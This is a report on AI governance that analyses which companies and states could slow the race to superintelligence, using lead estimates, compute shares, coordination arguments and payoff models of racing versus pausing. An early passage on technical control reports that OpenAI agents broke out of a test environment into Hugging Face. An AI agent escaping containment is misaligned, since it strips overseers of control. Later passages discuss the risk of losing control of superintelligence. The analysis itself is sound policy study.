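# Who controls the transition to superintelligence: the actors, their incentives and the missing means of restraint

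## What it means to control the transition to superintelligence

Superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of systems, that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one. The term sets a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). The transition is the period from today's AI systems to superintelligence, including the choices people make about how, and how fast, to build AI. Several companies and states are competing during this transition, and many of the people involved say they would prefer to go more slowly. Whether any of them could slow it down depends first on what control means.

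A developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek. A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, its weights. In a training run, which can last for months, the developer's computers adjust those weights until the model performs well. Training and running a model both take compute, which is computing power supplied by specialised chips in data centres.

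Training has two main phases. In pre-training the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and in post-training it practises particular tasks and the developer reinforces good results. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 percent by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67 percent to 7 percent. A promise to "pause training" is therefore ambiguous, since a developer could halt only its pre-training and keep using most of its training compute.

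### Control of a system and control of the transition

When engineers talk about controlling AI, they usually mean technical control, which is the ability of the people who run a system to make it do what they intend and to shut it down if it doesn't. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Martin describes this in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* as OpenAI effectively losing control of its technology.

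Controlling the transition means determining how fast developers build superintelligent systems and under which rules. This is different from technical control, which is the ability to make a model obey. A company could have perfect technical control of every model it owns and still be unable to slow its industry down. A government that doesn't employ anyone with that technical knowledge could still have the power to close every data centre in its territory.

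Control also differs from influence. An actor has influence if others take its views or actions into account, and control if the outcome depends on its choice. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. His call had a great deal of influence, but it would amount to control only if some capability then arrived later or in a different form than it otherwise would have.

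### Stop, slow, steer

An actor may be able to stop a development, slow it, or steer it by changing what developers build and under which safeguards. It may have one of these powers without the others.

Stopping requires the most restraint, because everyone able to build superintelligence must hold back permanently. Martin finds a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the belief that somebody will eventually invent the technology if it is possible, and that an indefinite pause is therefore impractical. Slowing requires less restraint, because developers can keep increasing capabilities as long as safety work can keep up. People in the industry call this pacing.

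A developer can steer its own products without anyone's consent. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts it mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme, though its choice binds only its own customers.

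What an actor can do also depends on whether it acts alone or in a group. Unilateral restraint means holding back without any assurance that rivals will do the same. Its weakness is substitution, where a rival does what the restrained actor would have done, so the restraint changes little. A group that includes every likely substitute avoids this problem, but its members have to find a way to act together.

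### A test for control over the pace

An actor controls the pace if holding back would change when anyone first reaches a given capability. Delaying its own model is not enough, because every developer can do that.

Suppose the leading developer stops all work for *P* months. Its lead, the time by which it is ahead of the next developer, is *L* months, and the follower keeps its speed. The first arrival then slips by whichever number is smaller:

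delay = min(*P*, *L*)

Suppose the leader is six months of work away from a capability, and a follower is four months behind. Without a pause, the leader reaches it in month 6 and the follower in month 10. If the leader now stops for twelve months, it reaches the capability in month 18, but the follower still gets there in month 10. The pause delays the frontier, meaning the most capable AI that anyone has, by four months, and the other eight months only change who is in front.

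A leader that pauses alone delays the frontier by at most the length of its lead. The same limit applies if it only slows down. At half speed, it loses half a month of progress every month, so a four-month lead is gone after eight months. A follower that stops does not delay the frontier at all, unless the leader was hurrying because of it.

All of this assumes that the follower carries on as before. If it does not, the result changes, as the same example shows:

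| What the follower does when the leader stops for twelve months | Follower arrives | Leader arrives | Delay of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | month 10 | month 18 | 4 months |
| Keeps its speed until it has caught up with the leader's last model, then works at half speed | month 16 | month 18 | 10 months |
| Stops for twelve months too | month 22 | month 18 | 12 months |
| Works a quarter faster | month 8 | month 18 | 2 months |

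In the half-speed case, the follower depends on the leader. It may copy the leader's methods, use the leader's models for its own research, or use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Once the leader stops, the follower soon has nothing better to learn from. Many observers believe that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, though several of the developers deny it. If the observers are right, a pause by the leaders would delay the frontier by more than their lead.

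A follower may also slow down for reasons of its own. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills. This is weak evidence of slowing, since Z.ai limited who could use the model but did not stop building, and Axios described Chinese developers as forging ahead while some American ones delayed releases. It is just as possible that a follower speeds up because it gains the leader's customers and staff during the pause, in which case the delay is shorter than the lead.

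A group of developers can also slow down without being overtaken, but only by as much as its lead over the strongest developer outside the group. In his September essay, which Qian quotes, Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, those projects will pull ahead.

### Who is ahead in December 2026

Three American developers build the strongest models, and those models are nearly equal in ability. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Tom's Hardware reports that Fable 5.2 ranks first on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, with 65 points. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compiles the index, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second. Fable reaches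 its score only at its most expensive setting. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that one setting he considers more reasonable leaves "everyone" tied at 62. The ranking also depends on the choice of tests. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their 206 tasks from eleven fields, but judge it poor at software engineering.

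Judging by released models, each of these companies appears to be weeks ahead of the next. If only one of them paused and the others kept their speed, the pause would delay the frontier by about that much.

Meta also scores above the Chinese developers on the index. The highest-scoring Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI, has 47 points. Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi are the other Chinese developers near the front.

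### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates of the wider gap compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's interface. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed models are American, so the comparison roughly measures the gap between the two countries, though some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, are closed.

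To express a gap in months, an analyst takes the follower's score and looks up when a leading model first reached it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this method to calculate that GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind, because it matched a closed model that was 3.4 months old. The best closed model at the time scored nine points higher. The method measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, whereas the delay test depends on how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two figures agree only if both sides keep improving at their recent pace.

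The research institute Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the institute's later results on narrower subjects, which show longer lags of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in September and six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October.

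Two government bodies have tested how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro simulated hacking tasks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, they performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier, a shorter lag than the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. AISI warned against inferring anything about other capabilities from these results. It also declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. The first evidence came in July, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in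 a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

The longest measured lag for general capability is about eight months, which is how far CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the American frontier in May 2026. The evaluation covered cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI used a method from school testing that gives each model *i* an ability θ<sub>i</sub> and each task *j* a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>), where σ is a curve that converts any number into a probability. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together from the models' results, then compared abilities over time.

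On the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish, the same model seemed only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more credible, even though CAISI belongs to the government of one of the competitors, because it committed to its test suite in advance and included tests that are not public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, supports this, finding that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It may somewhat overstate the difference between public and private tests, because people who run private tests often access open models through outside providers, whose service can degrade the results.

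*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports a much smaller gap. Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that the best Chinese models trailed by only 3 percent on benchmark scores, based on 81.1 points against 83.4 on a single leaderboard. This percentage can't be converted into a length of time, so it is little help in estimating how long the leaders could pause without being overtaken. In late November, Tom's Hardware forecast that the gap would grow to as much as nine months as Chinese developers lost access to rented chips and found distillation harder.

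A lead of four to eight months fits the better general measurements. A joint pause by all American developers could be expected to delay the frontier by no more than that if Chinese developers kept their speed. The true lead could be longer or shorter, because developers hold back models that nobody outside can test. In September, OpenAI disclosed that it had a model more powerful than the version of Astra it was then selling. Nobody has settled how much of its lead the leading side would be willing to give up, either. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, no one had a clear answer.

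### How compute is divided

In a policy paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. Anthropic has a stake in this claim because it argues in the paper for keeping that lead, but Qian also regards advanced chips and memory as China's binding constraint. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but cannot use the surplus for AI without the chips.

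The United States holds roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent, according to Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect, in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*. Miailhe gives no source or date, and does not say whether he counts the chips located in a country or the chips its companies use. The two counts can differ a good deal, because data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented capacity to Chinese firms. The figures are still good enough to rank the three and to show that the United States has roughly five times China's capacity. Rival companies own and rent the American share, and each decides separately what to train.

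### Why the question became urgent in 2026

AI began to speed up its own development. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, as Curi and colleagues report. By then the public had already seen a concrete case of lost control in the Hugging Face break-in. Faster progress also shortens the leaders' head start. If open and closed models both improved twice as fast, the eight points that separated them in Epoch's measurement would amount to two months instead of four, and a pause by the leaders could delay the frontier by only half as long.

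## The argument that no one can stop alone

In January 2026, eight months before he called for a slowdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was very simple, so if one company did not build it, others would do so "nearly as fast". If every company in the democratic countries held back, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw no way to persuade them to stop, because the technology had so much economic and military value and nobody had a meaningful way to enforce an agreement. Even modest rules met resistance, he wrote, because AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, a situation he called "the trap".

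The conclusion that nobody can stop is convenient for Amodei, who runs one of the competing companies, but others described the same pattern long before Anthropic existed. In *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander (2014) wrote about multipolar traps, competitions in which anyone who sacrifices a shared value gains an advantage, until everybody has sacrificed it. He uses Moloch, a demon in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, as a name for a system that everyone hates and nobody runs. Picturing the system as an agent, he explains, makes it obvious that no agent is there (the passage is reproduced in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*). Zvi, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, counts fourteen examples in the essay, including fishermen who would all gain from using filters but cannot punish anyone who refuses. In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in a paper on technological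 determinism that military and economic competition can push societies into technologies they would not have chosen.

### The five premises

Put together, these writers' reasoning comes to five premises:

1. Substitution: if one actor holds back, another does the work.
2. Penalty: whoever holds back loses money, staff, influence or security.
3. Selection: leaders who accept the penalty lose their positions, or rivals overtake them.
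4. No common authority: no actor has authority over all the others.
5. No binding mechanism: no arrangement exists that makes each actor's restraint conditional on the others' restraint, with a way to check it and a cost for breaking it.

The conclusion is that no participant can override the competition alone.

Short of using force, a single actor has three ways to halt a competition. It can stop its own work, order the others to stop, or offer to stop if they do. If it stops its own work, others take its place. It cannot order the others to stop because there is no common authority over them, and nobody can rely on its offer because no mechanism makes it binding. If these three premises hold, no actor can halt the competition alone without force.

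The penalty and selection explain why few actors try to stop. A penalty can exist without substitution. For example, a factory that stops polluting a river loses money, but the river gets cleaner. When there is also substitution, the actor bears the penalty and achieves almost nothing. Selection explains why an unusually principled leader may not change the outcome for long.

### Substitution

In February 2025 Dafoe, by then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave the podcast 80,000 Hours a historical reason to expect that if one developer stops, another will take its place. Researchers understood how to train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts them in small steps to reduce their errors, well before they could afford enough compute to do much with it. Once compute became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment. If one researcher had missed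 the breakthrough, another would probably have made it soon afterwards.

That describes the discovery of a method, which can take few resources. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, and few organisations have them. Amodei himself relies on this scarcity when he says he wants democratic countries to deny authoritarian ones chips and chipmaking equipment, and to use the time gained to build AI more carefully. If that can work, not everyone can take the place of whoever stops. He answers that it would work for a few years at most, because the countries cut off would eventually make their own chips.

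Rivals also need time to take the place of a leader that stops, so stopping still delays the frontier by up to the length of the leader's lead. The premise is therefore a strong objection to trying to stop AI alone, but a much weaker one to trying to delay it a little.

### The penalty for holding back

In a scenario from a Financial Express opinion piece, OpenAI gives its next model six more months of safety testing while Anthropic and Google continue at full speed. OpenAI could lose its technological lead. Because the top developers are only weeks apart, it would probably fall well behind.

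Holding firm to a principle doesn't always cost a company money. Many people warned Amodei that Anthropic would suffer if it kept supporting AI regulation and export controls against the US government's wishes. He writes that its valuation grew more than sixfold in the year it did so. He also notes that some companies have said they will accept meaningful commercial costs to stop their models from helping bioterrorists. But criticising a policy doesn't delay a product, and a company can still sell a model that refuses to help with biological weapons for other uses. Neither case is evidence of whether a company could survive a six-month pause.

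Most of the penalty for holding back comes from being the only developer to do so. If the same rules applied to every frontier developer, safety would no longer be a competitive disadvantage, according to the Financial Express piece.

### Selection

The notes *Meditations On Moloch* summarise the argument in Alexander's essay that once one competitor gains by giving up a shared value, the others must give it up too or lose their place to someone less scrupulous. Dafoe applies the same reasoning to whole societies. Any group can ignore a new technology until a rival gains an advantage from it, but then the group must adopt it or lose resources to the rival. In the interview he said that technology only opens the door and "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

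His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. By Dafoe's account, Japan lost the technology and lived without it for about 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and demanded trade. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan had a new government that set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Japan held out that long only because it was an island. AI developers have no such protection from one another.

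This is a single case, and Dafoe chose it because it is unusually clear. He said that outside pressure is harder to see in most cases because people respond to it in advance. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for planes to crash, and leaders likewise imagine defeat and change course before it happens. An AI company can therefore race even if no cautious company has failed yet.

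The theory is also difficult to test. When leaders race because they imagine losing, a critic can say they are driven by an ideology of capitalism or national greatness, which people could give up. Dafoe accepts that the evidence can be read this way. Many historians and sociologists of technology, known as social constructivists, prefer such explanations because when they study a technology's development closely, they find people making choices. Dafoe replies that close study can miss large patterns, and that a pattern can be real before anyone can explain it, as when people first noticed that the tides follow the Moon.

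Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of technology, because they fear attack or coercion by other countries. If they are right, better relations between states would weaken the pressure to keep going.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish competitors, and that the outlook is much better if people are only 95 percent selfish. That may be true of many everyday competitions. But stopping AI requires every capable developer to hold back, so the least restrained one decides the result. Suppose that six developers each independently have a 90 percent chance of holding back. The chance that all six do so is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 53 percent. Their decisions are not actually independent, since developers watch one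 another closely. If one company showed restraint or haste, the others could become more likely to do the same.

Selection may also be too slow to matter. If the transition lasts only a few years, a leader who accepts the penalty might still be in charge when the most important decisions come. Dafoe himself said that much depends on the ideas and character of a few people at decisive moments in history, and that this was part of why he joined DeepMind. The leader's company has less time, though, because rivals that are weeks behind can overtake it long before its board replaces anyone.

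### No common authority and no binding mechanism

A government can order every developer in its country to stop. Amodei accepts this, and expects a common legal framework to manage the race between companies in democracies. The premise that no actor has authority over all the others is true between states, which have no government above them. Alexander considered authoritarian rule as a way to end harmful competition, but concluded that a society under it probably could not compete with foreign societies free of those constraints. A government that stops its own developers has the same problem as a company that stops alone, although its lead may be longer.

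The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities can restrain themselves and protect a shared resource without a ruler when they are small and clearly bounded, can monitor their members, and punish violations in proportion to their seriousness. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, cites her work but doubts that AI meets such conditions. It helps that there are few frontier developers, but the monitoring condition is much harder to meet because most of their work happens on private computers.

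The last premise, that no binding mechanism exists, is about the present, and people can still build one. The Financial Express piece describes how the United States and the Soviet Union could not trust each other to hold back either, but eventually created ways for both to limit the nuclear arms race.

Dasdan replies that AI is harder to restrain than nuclear weapons were, partly because compliance is harder to check. His working paper, which he describes as preliminary, lists five conditions that together produce a failure to coordinate:

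- There are several independent actors.
- Each has a choice between two options, one of which harms the others.
- The harmful option pays better whatever the others do.
- Everyone would be better off if all avoided it.
- Enforcement is difficult.

Difficult enforcement is one of the framework's conditions, so showing that an AI agreement would be hard to enforce requires separate evidence. Dasdan cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on governing such weapons. Countries at war with each other have the least reason to trust an agreement, so the example is weak evidence about rival companies or states at peace.

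Amodei's pessimism about authoritarian states also assumes that they will keep wanting powerful AI as much as they do now. A reader of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a review of his essay, asked whether Amodei might still find evidence of danger that would cause China to stop. Such evidence could change what a government wants, but the government would still need some way of knowing that its rivals had stopped too.

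### What does not follow

Suppose the five bakers in a town would all like to close on Mondays. If only one closes, the customers go to the other four, and the town buys as much bread as before. But the five can easily stop Monday bread sales by all closing, so it would be a mistake to infer that the group can't do it because no single member can.

The group may still fail to do what it is able to do. The bakers may not trust one another, or a supermarket outside the town may stay open, in which case the five of them are not the whole group. Amodei argues similarly in his essay that one company cannot stop AI because other companies would continue, and that even all the companies in democracies together cannot stop it because authoritarian countries would continue. In each case he shows that an incomplete group fails. His objection to an agreement that includes the authoritarian countries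 rests on their strong interest in AI and the lack of enforcement, both of which could change.

Even if the participants could never agree to stop, superintelligence would not be inevitable. Developers might run into a technical problem they can't solve, run short of chips, or each decide separately that the next model isn't worth its cost. Anyone who calls superintelligence inevitable has to show that none of these things will prevent it.

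Amodei writes that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor. That claim leaves open when people will build it and with which safeguards. In the same essay, he sees a path to "a slight moderation" in its development.

### Belief in inevitability

In December 2022 Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, published an essay called *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She argued that people worried about AI had largely dismissed slowing it down as infeasible, without much serious thought.

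The belief that no agreement could work can help make itself true. An official who holds it will not pay for research into verifying agreements. Without verification, rival governments have no reason to trust each other's promises, so they make no agreement. The next official sees that no agreements exist and concludes that they are impossible.

Amodei calls the idea that AI will inevitably bring doom both false and self-fulfilling. He doesn't ask whether the same is true of the idea that a slowdown is untenable, though that idea could equally discourage people from trying.

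Some critics of AI developers complain more broadly that talking about artificial general intelligence as inevitable deprives citizens of the chance to imagine something different. Dafoe answered in his interview that activists need an accurate picture of what is possible, because if they push where competition will cancel out their efforts, they waste energy that could have had a lasting effect elsewhere.

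Both positions are reasonable, but they apply to different premises. Grace's argument does little to weaken substitution, because a change of opinion does not take away a rival's chips. It is much more persuasive about binding mechanisms, which people will build only if they believe in them. Even then, several governments or companies would have to change their minds, and each would have to know that the others had.

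### Whether "someone else would do it" is an excuse

People also defend their work on AI by saying that it does no harm, since someone else would build the same AI anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of defence in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons on the grounds that someone else would take it otherwise.

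Glover judged actions mainly by their consequences, so he took the defence seriously. If another scientist would do the same work just as well, refusing the job does not prevent the harm. But a refusal can have other effects, such as encouraging colleagues to refuse. Glover also denied that a contribution is harmless because it is too small to notice. He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a hundred beans for lunch. If every bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone's meal, but the villagers have nothing left to eat.

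Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows both sides of this. He had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic, and reportedly gave up unvested shares when he left. Anthropic can presumably replace him, so his departure may hardly have slowed its research. His public warning that developers were racing towards superintelligence without knowing how to control it had a wider effect, and the Financial Express piece opens with it.

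The defence becomes weaker when every developer uses it. If six developers each continue because the other five would, each one's excuse is true only because the other five rely on it too, and together they could prevent the outcome they cause. The defence may excuse a developer for not stopping alone, but not for refusing to help create an arrangement under which all of them would stop.

Some people see replaceability as a positive reason to take part, since a careful person might take the place of a careless one. Dafoe gave a reason of this kind for joining DeepMind, saying he wanted to strengthen decision makers who understood the stakes and cared about safety. This is plausible for an employee filling an existing post, but a new company usually adds a competitor instead of replacing one. If it catches up with the leaders, their leads shrink and each has more to lose by holding back.

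## When racing is the best reply and when it is not

An actor that stops alone achieves little if its rivals carry on, but it might choose to stop if it knew that they would too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

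Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take this exchange as a sign that each company would slow down, but only if its rivals did. But a company that wants everyone to pause, and would then quietly keep going itself, could give the same answers. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes these two cases.

### Two states and four outcomes

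An actor's best reply is the choice that serves it best, given what the others do. Two choices form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other, so neither actor gains by changing its choice alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it.

In a hypothetical example constructed for this report, two equally strong states are developing superintelligence, and each decides whether to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes full safety precautions, which slow it down, but it can still win. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states, whichever causes it.

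If both states make the same choice, each wins with probability 0.5. A state that pauses against a racer wins with probability 0.2. A racer that wins causes a catastrophe with probability 0.15, while a winner that paused never does.

A state that races alone therefore wins with probability 0.8. Its chance of a safe win is 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68, and the chance of a catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, so racing alone is worth 0.68 − 0.12C. The same method gives the other three payoffs:

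| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.12C |
| Race | 0.68 − 0.12C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

Against a rival that pauses, pausing is better if 0.5 is more than 0.68 − 0.12C, which is true when C is above 1.5. Against a rival that races, pausing is better if 0.2 − 0.12C is more than 0.425 − 0.15C, which is true when C is above 7.5. These two numbers divide the example into three games:

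| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | Both race | Race alone | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.56 | 0.08 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| C = 3 | 0.5 | −0.025 | 0.32 | −0.16 | Assurance game |
| C = 10 | 0.5 | −1.075 | −0.52 | −1 | Pausing is always best |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. At C = 1, both states race and each gets 0.275, though each would get 0.5 if both paused. More trust would not help, because a state that is certain its rival will pause gets 0.56 by racing. The payoffs have to change, and a penalty of slightly more than 0.06 for breaking a mutual pause would be enough.

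In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if and only if it trusts the other to hold back too. At C = 3 there are two equilibria, one in which both states pause and one in which both race. By pausing, a state gains 0.18 if the rival pauses and loses 0.135 if the rival races, so pausing is the better choice if the state thinks the rival is at least 43 percent likely to pause. The trust needed falls as the catastrophe gets worse, from 73 percent at C = 2 to 15 percent at C = 5.

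Above 7.5, a state pauses even if it is sure that its rival will race. It gives up most of its chance of winning to cut the risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to 12 percent. Pausing is rational, but it gives the state very little control over the outcome.

The order of moves also matters. If one state publicly pauses first at C = 3, its rival gets 0.5 by pausing and 0.32 by racing, so it pauses too. At C = 1, the rival would take advantage of the pause by racing. Hassabis's answer is compatible with both games, since players in each prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race.

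### Whether the race is a problem of trust

People who want their country to race for superintelligence often argue that the first state to have it will dominate all others militarily. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this assumption but argue that it gives states reasons not to race. If superintelligence can defeat any army, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it is finished. Losing control of such a system would threaten the survival of the state that built it. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government.

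Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would rather have no superintelligence than a race for it. They call the situation a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets nothing.

They also show why a state that sees the danger may still go ahead. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 percent. It also believes that if it holds back, China has a 20 percent chance of building superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. Since 10 percent is less than 20, it goes ahead. If it put China's chance below 10 percent, it would do better to wait.

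If defeat and catastrophe are equally bad, then C = 0 in the worked example, and racing is the best reply to whatever the other state does. Katzke and Futerman reach a different conclusion because restraint in their paper means that neither state builds superintelligence, so neither is defeated. In the worked example, a mutual pause makes development safe, but one of the two states still wins.

Suppose instead that holding back means stopping altogether. A lone racer then always wins, and wins safely with probability 0.85. At C = 0, a state would join a mutual stop only if it valued the present balance of power at more than 0.85, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. A state that mainly wants security may well value it that highly, and Katzke and Futerman assume that states are of this kind. Two states that want dominance might not, which would put them in a prisoner's dilemma.

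Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, do not choose between the two games. They derive a formula for the border between them. Two countries either develop AGI at a baseline speed or accelerate at the expense of safety. The winner gets A, the loser gets B, and a country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival wins with probability *x*, which is less than 0.5. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

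(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, which is the increase in its chance of winning multiplied by how much more first place is worth than second. If *x* is 0.2 and first place is worth 1 more than second, the border lies at a cost of 0.3. At higher costs, the countries are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

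In their model, a country never holds back against a rival that accelerates. Both countries suffer the full harm as soon as one of them accelerates, so a country gains no safety by holding back alone. In the worked example, holding back alone makes a country three percentage points safer, and only that small gain makes it worthwhile above C = 7.5. The argument that no one can stop alone assumes complete substitution, meaning that one country's restraint does not reduce the risk at all. If that is so, even a terrified state will race against a racing rival.

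The RAND report also models a version in which the countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, they can deter each other from rushing by threatening to accelerate permanently after a violation. This works as long as they are better off in the meantime developing carefully than all rushing. When AGI is close, few rounds remain to punish a violation, so the threat is a much weaker deterrent. On this reasoning, restraint is easier to arrange early in the transition than late.

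### When one state is ahead

Equal strength is a special case. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, compare a frontrunner with a laggard. They use four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's advantage in compute, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses a safe race gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 it gets nothing.
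- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states and can be larger than the value of winning.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, stands for how little anyone knows about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is high, a lead or a shortcut is less likely to decide the race.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>). A state that races alone multiplies its odds of winning by e<sup>0.15/σ</sup>. The worked example uses this model with no gap (Δ = 0) and W = 1, and assumes that racing alone improves a state's odds from 1:1 to 4:1.

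Roussel and colleagues find four possible worlds. In Preemption, which is most likely when the states are nearly level, the only equilibrium is for both to race. Trust is the assurance game. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance of winning.

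Suppose one state in the worked example has a 90 percent chance of winning if both race or both pause. The paper's formulas imply that this leader pauses whatever its rival does once C is above 0.7. If the leader pauses, the laggard has a 10 percent chance of winning if it also pauses and a 31 percent chance if it races, so it races until C reaches 3.5. Between those two values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which is the Subversion outcome.

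Above 3.5, both states pause without needing to trust each other, because the laggard knows that the leader will pause in any case. With two equal states, trust was necessary up to 7.5. Restraint can therefore be easier to reach when one side has a clear lead than when the race is close. The leading American developers are only weeks apart, so their race is much closer than the one between the United States and China.

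Uncertainty also helps, because a shortcut is less tempting if nobody can tell whether it will win the race. For equal states, doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the first threshold from about 1.6 to 0.8 and the second from about 8.9 to 2.2.

The 15 percent chance that a racing winner causes a catastrophe also comes from this preprint. Roussel and colleagues chose it after comparing several surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. An older survey reported a 31 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

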